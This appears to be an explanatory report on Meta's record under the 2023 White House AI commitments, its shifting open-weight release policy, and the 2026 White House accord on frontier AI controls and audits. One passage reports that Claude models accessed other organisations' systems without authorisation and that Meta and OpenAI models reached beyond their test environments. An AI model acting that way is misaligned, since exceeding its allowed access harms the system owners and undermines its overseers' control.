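Promise 7 commits companies "generally" to several aims, including AI safety research, privacy and the protection of children. Meta got the point for safety research because it had published research and released safety tools for developers. It got the privacy point for a guide to privacy in generative AI and for enlarging its privacy teams. It did not get the point for empowering its trust and safety staff, which only Google and Inflection got.

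Meta received the child protection point for its work with Thorn, a non-profit group, and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children against child sexual abuse material. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms, which stops anyone but the sender and the recipient from reading a message, prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation there. They still gave Meta the point because their rule was to credit any constructive step, even when a company's other conduct contradicted it. Encryption also protects privacy, another aim of promise 7, and the promise includes no guidance on what to do when privacy and child protection conflict.

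A clearer case came in August 2025, when Reuters reported that Meta had permitted its chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with children. *Senators press Meta on AI chatbots* (Chalfant, 2025) reports that a bipartisan group of senators, including Brian Schatz, Katie Britt and Josh Hawley, then wrote to Zuckerberg. Hawley had also written to him about the LLaMA leak in 2023. The senators said that children's wellbeing "should not be sacrificed in the race for AI development". They wanted Meta to stop targeting advertising at minors, set up a system for referring users to mental health services, and spend more on research into how chatbots affect children's development.

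A Meta spokesperson replied that the company's policies prohibited both content that sexualises children and sexualised role play between adults and minors. The spokesperson acknowledged that notes had been added to the underlying policy document, but called them "erroneous" and said they had been removed.

Promise 7 is so loosely worded that nobody could prove a breach. Still, guidance that allows a chatbot to have such conversations with a child is very hard to reconcile with a commitment to protect children, even if someone added it by mistake. The scope clause is no defence, because it does not limit promise 7. Of Meta's known actions since the signing, this guidance probably comes closest to breaking one of the eight promises in substance. Promise 7 is mainly a promise to prioritise research on the harm AI does to society, so Meta had already promised something close to the research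 into children's development that the senators requested.

The affair would not have changed Meta's score even if it had become public before the end of 2024, because the researchers excluded news reports and, under their rule, the partnerships would have earned the point anyway.

### Two points from before the signing

Meta's two points on promise 8 have a different problem, which is that both rest on sources from 2022, the year before the commitments existed. The researchers had asked their automated search for material from 2023 onwards, so these points don't fit their own approach well. One point was for a partnership with Carnegie Mellon University on using AI against climate change, and the other was for a free course in deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, which Meta built with Georgia Tech. No company got the third point, for helping citizens understand AI. Meta had held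 a forum where randomly chosen members of the public gave their views on the principles for AI chatbots, but the researchers decided that this did not teach citizens about the technology.

Meta's place just behind the leading four companies is fairly secure even after correcting its score for these problems. With the disputed point on promise 4 added, Meta would have 21 out of 30. Without the 2022 projects and the child protection point, and with promise 4 unchanged, it would have 17. If the other companies' scores stay the same, both totals are below Microsoft's 22 and above IBM's 16.

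The scope clause is a stronger reason not to read the score as a list of broken promises. Seven of Meta's ten missing points fall under promises 1, 3, 4 and 6, which apply only to models in scope. If the July wording applied to Meta and the frontier moved with each new release, Llama 3.3 may never have been covered. Meta would then have lost those seven points for not doing what the text describes, but without breaking a promise.

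### What Meta would have done anyway

A high score doesn't show that the commitments changed Meta's behaviour. The law firm Slaughter and May made the same point about all the companies in *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies*, noting that they already red-teamed their models before release. Meta had done so with Llama 2, and it said in its account for the British summit that the promises reflected existing practice.

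The other companies' scores also support this. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 44.6% for those that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues suspected that the first group's existing practices fitted the promises better.

The commitments are more likely to have influenced the steps Meta took after signing them. The strongest example is joining the Frontier Model Forum, because promise 2 required companies to set up or join such a body and Meta had stayed out at first. Meta's labelling of AI images also came after the signing, but the 2024 elections in the United States and many other countries gave it another reason to act. In February of that year, it joined 26 other companies in a separate pledge against deceptive AI election content. Nobody outside the company can tell which promise, if either, led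 to the labelling.

Meta has said little that would settle what it did about each promise. In 2024, MIT Technology Review put that question to the seven original signers, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found evidence of progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, and less on information sharing, reporting of flaws by outsiders, and public reporting. Merve Hickok, an AI policy expert at the University of Michigan, saw "some good practices" in the companies' own products, but thought they were nowhere near good governance or the protection of rights at large, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Hickok tech companies nowhere near developing safe and trustworthy AI*.

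The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, tried again that winter. It wrote to all 27 signers of the election pledge and asked those that had also signed the White House commitments to report on both. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) says twelve companies responded. The published replies include one from Amazon (2025) and ones from Google and OpenAI that go through the eight White House promises one at a time, but none from Meta. The center found that outsiders often could not verify what companies said about themselves, so a reply from Meta would not have proved much, but Meta could have used it to say which of its practices were new.

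## Meta's later release policy and the 2026 White House accord

Zuckerberg told senators in September 2023 that Meta would reconsider open release if AI came close to superintelligence. In April 2026, Meta kept the weights of its new flagship model private. By October it was publishing large models again, and Zuckerberg was citing the approach of superintelligence as a reason to spread AI widely. Meta's safety promises to the federal government remained voluntary. In September 2026, Meta signed a second White House pledge, which Zuckerberg had reportedly drafted.

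### From Llama 3.1 to a closed flagship

Zuckerberg made a new case for open release in July 2024, the month Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B. Fortune (2025) quotes him calling open source "necessary for a positive AI future" because it spreads the benefits of AI and keeps a few companies from holding all the power. He also thought open release was safer, expecting that if everyone had models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to check bad actors (Techedt, 2025).

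That argument fits cyberattacks better than biological ones. A defender with more computers can run the same model over its own software and repair flaws before an attacker finds them. Extra computing power helps much less against a pathogen, because someone still has to make and distribute a vaccine.

Zuckerberg had commercial reasons too. He expected competition to stay so close that publishing any one model would give rivals little advantage. Meta also didn't make its money by selling access to models, so giving Llama away cost it no revenue. He allowed for an exception, saying on a podcast that year that a significant change in capabilities might make open release unsafe.

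Meta published a more precise rule in February 2025. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* ties decisions about a model to the catastrophic outcomes it could help someone bring about, through cyberattacks or through chemical and biological weapons. It has three risk levels:

- **Critical:** the model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. Meta stops development.
- **High:** the model gives significant uplift towards such an attack but does not enable it. Meta does not release the model.
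- **Moderate:** the model gives no significant uplift. Meta may release it.

Unlike the 2023 commitments, this policy included test results that would oblige Meta to hold a model back. It also replaced Zuckerberg's vague condition about superintelligence with one about uplift, which could stop a release much earlier. But Meta itself decides which level a model has reached, and it can rewrite the policy. Meta's later *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* added a third area, loss of control, which is close to the self-replication risk that Meta had not specifically tested for in 2024.

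On 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg published a letter on "personal superintelligence". *Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of its 'superintelligence' AI models* (Bellan, 2025) quotes a passage in which he wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". This was more or less the reconsideration he had promised the Senate, although in that passage he did not say which concerns or models he meant.

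Eight months later, Meta launched Muse Spark without publishing its weights. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from the company's earlier strategy. AI Tool Briefing's *Meta's Muse Spark Drops* noted that developers could still download the older Llama 4.

| Model | Launch | What Meta did with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | Published them |
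| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Published them |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Kept them private |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | Summer 2026 | Published a version in October 2026 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2026 | Had not decided at launch |
| Muse Wonder | Autumn 2026 | Had not said at launch |

### The return to open release

In an essay on 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon", as quoted in Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*. The same day Meta published Muse Glimmer, which was small enough to run on a personal computer. It had 30 billion weights, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta also promised to publish a version of the much larger Muse Spark 1.2, and to have its independent board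 approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether models met them.

In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg expected people to be able to use superintelligence "in the next few years". In 2023, that expectation would have been his reason to reconsider publishing weights. Instead, he now described a balance of power as the foundation of safety and treated the concentration of AI in a few hands as the main danger.

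However, spreading superintelligence widely does not require publishing its weights. The essay promises free versions for billions of people and an auction to set the price of extra computing power, and Meta could provide both from its own servers.

Fortune (2026) quoted one critic of the essay, Aguirre, who called Meta's path one of "human replacement and disempowerment" and wanted governments to arrange a pause in advanced AI development. Another criticism, from the newsletter Platformer, was that Zuckerberg's policy requests closely matched Meta's business interests. He wanted faster approval of data centres, fewer restrictions on training data and legal protection for distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026), he defended distillation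 on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe".

Meta released the larger model on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a system with 816 billion weights that can run on two Apple desktop computers. The company said it gave the model extra safety training because its weights would be open. It also said the model met the thresholds for release under what it now called the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework.

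Users can undo such training. The same announcement recommends software for training the model further but does not mention testing a copy with its safeguards removed. Meta published detailed results in a model card, but it made the weights available for download before releasing the full evaluation report, which it said would be "available soon".

### Safety and commercial reasons

Meta's own statements point to safety as a possible reason for closing Muse Spark. In 2025, Zuckerberg had warned of new risks, and the company had a policy of withholding dangerous models. He had also told senators to expect a more guarded approach.

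The commercial explanation fits the sequence of events better. The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* reported that Meta had started to prioritise models it could keep proprietary and charge for. *Life After Llama*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that Meta was already previewing paid access to Muse Spark for selected customers and positioning itself to compete for business customers. Once Meta sold access to its models, Zuckerberg could no longer argue that giving them away cost nothing.

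The October release is further evidence that the first Muse Spark was not too dangerous to publish in April. If it had been, the version of its successor that Meta published six months later would probably have been too dangerous as well. Meta may have published a weaker version of Muse Spark 1.2, or extra safety training may have made the model safe enough to publish. But safety training can be removed, so it is a poor reason to think a dangerous model had become safe.

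Meta appears to have settled on publishing models after it has something newer to sell. By the time Muse Spark Open came out, the company had already launched Muse Spark 1.3. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta would not say whether it would publish that model's weights. The delay protects revenue, but it can also help safety if Meta uses the months when a model runs on its own servers to find dangerous behaviour before an irreversible release. Commercial motives probably explain most of the change, and safety probably affected how Meta prepared the models it did publish.

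### Zuckerberg's call with Trump

The US government was also reconsidering how to oversee AI in the summer of 2026. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary review of certain frontier models before release, according to the news site PPC Land. In July, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a body that would assess the most advanced models before they were widely deployed. It would be modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, preferred a voluntary body like the one that rates films.

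Zuckerberg and Trump discussed a national regulator by phone in the week of 17 August. Accounts differ on how far Zuckerberg opposed it. *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) cites Politico's report that he raised concerns about the idea, under a headline that Zuckerberg "reportedly rang Trump".

The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026) gives a milder account than its headline suggests. Citing Business Insider and a senior White House official, it reports that Trump called Zuckerberg, who argued that the people appointed to the body should share Trump's light-touch approach but did not ask him to scrap the plan.

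Even the milder version would matter, because a regulator's leaders largely decide how strict it is. But the official's account does not show that the call changed the policy. The industry would have had a large role under either proposal. Constantin observed that companies would fund the FINRA-style body that oversaw them, and described a pattern of binding reviews becoming voluntary after contact with industry.

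### How the 2026 accord arose

Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, about six weeks after the call. "Super intelligence" was the administration's new name for AI in general, so the title does not limit the accord to AI beyond human ability.

Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traces the idea to a conversation the week before at a state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping, where Zuckerberg sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, describes the next steps, citing reports by Semafor and Politico. Zuckerberg spoke to Jensen Huang of Nvidia about principles for the executives' next meeting with Trump and circulated a draft before a White House lunch. Huang helped gather support among the guests.

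Semafor relied on one unnamed source familiar with the matter and two others who confirmed the story, while Politico cited five unnamed people familiar with the meeting. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text, so Zuckerberg was probably the main author but not the only one. Meta declined to comment to Politico.

### The four layers, compared with 2023

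Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out what companies that train and deploy frontier models should establish:

1. Internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
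2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the teams and auditors and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The wording about hacking was a response to recent failures at the signers' companies. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments.

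| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Signers | Seven companies in July 2023, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon; nine more later | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX |
| Models covered | For most promises about particular models, only those above the industry frontier | Frontier models that the companies train and deploy |
| Testing | Red-teaming of major new releases, partly by independent experts | Continuous monitoring of capabilities and alignment |
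| Outside audit | No audit of whether companies kept their promises | An external auditor or evaluator of safety controls |
| Public reporting | Reports on each significant new model in scope | Not among the four layers; auditors report to a board committee |
| Weight security | Protection of unreleased weights in scope | Not among the four layers |
| Deadlines | None | None at signing; dates added on 3 December 2026 |
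| Penalties | None | None |

Amazon, Microsoft and Inflection, three of the original seven signers, did not sign the 2026 accord, although Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch.

External auditing of controls is the accord's clearest improvement on the 2023 commitments. In 2023, outside experts helped test models, but nobody outside the companies had the job of checking their safety procedures as a whole. The accord also covers fixing problems, whereas a company could satisfy the 2023 text by finding and reporting a danger.

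The main loss is public reporting. A board committee can demand changes that a journalist or researcher can't, but the public has no way of knowing whether it has done so. Independence is also especially difficult at Meta because Zuckerberg controls a majority of shareholder votes and can therefore decide who sits on the board.

The accord also fits closed models better than open ones. Meta can monitor a model in use on its own servers, but not a copy on someone else's machine. None of the four layers includes a test that a model must pass before a company publishes its weights. For an open model, the auditor would help most by checking the evidence before release, and Meta would have to arrange that voluntarily.

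These omissions suit Meta, which had scored zero on weight security under the 2023 commitments and missed two points on public reporting. They also suit other signers, and there is no evidence in the reporting that Zuckerberg left the subjects out to benefit Meta.

### The December dates

Representatives of all six companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the result as official deadlines for four central goals of a "nonbinding accord". A Reuters report, carried in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, gives the dates from the White House statement:

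- By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- Also by 31 January, each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

These dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its commitments, but they leave much to the companies' discretion. An auditor could start work before the minimum standards exist, and those standards are internal. The statement, as Reuters reported it, does not specify how much access auditors will have or whether anyone will publish their findings. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) noted that a company faces no penalty for missing a date.

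The White House announced the agreement on behalf of the whole group, and the Reuters report includes no separate comment from Meta on how it will meet the dates. Meta's promise in August to let its independent board approve release criteria overlaps with the accord's fourth layer, but goes further in covering the decision to release a model.

### A common start or a substitute for law

Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* quotes Zuckerberg telling reporters after the signing, "It is that this is a start." The main argument for the accord is speed. Fierce competitors agreed on a text within about a week of the state dinner, while Duball described Congress as at an impasse. Companies can hire auditors faster than a government can create an agency, and what the auditors learn could improve a later law. The signers also agreed to meet regularly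 to develop standards, and Mascellino reports that the accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into laws or regulations.

Critics had doubts about the pact's enforcement from the first day. Gold and Talcott (2026) raised the question that day in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, before the text was public. Trump called the pact "morally binding" and continued to oppose federal legislation. Johnson said that technological progress had made the proposals in an earlier House report obsolete. Alex Pascal, the executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm.

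The timing gives some support to the suspicion that the accord forestalls binding rules. Zuckerberg raised concerns about a regulator in August and reportedly drafted a voluntary alternative in September. A FINRA-style body could have examined a model before its wide release, while under the accord the companies hire their own auditors and decide what to release. But Trump was already reluctant to regulate, so the alternative to the accord may have been no federal action rather than a strong law. The accord also provides for later legislation, which makes it hard to read as a simple attempt to block a law.

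The accord is probably better than the 2023 commitments at finding faults in a company's safety procedures, but it is no better at compelling the company to fix them. If Meta's auditor warned against publishing a model and the board disagreed, the accord would give no outside body the power to stop the release.
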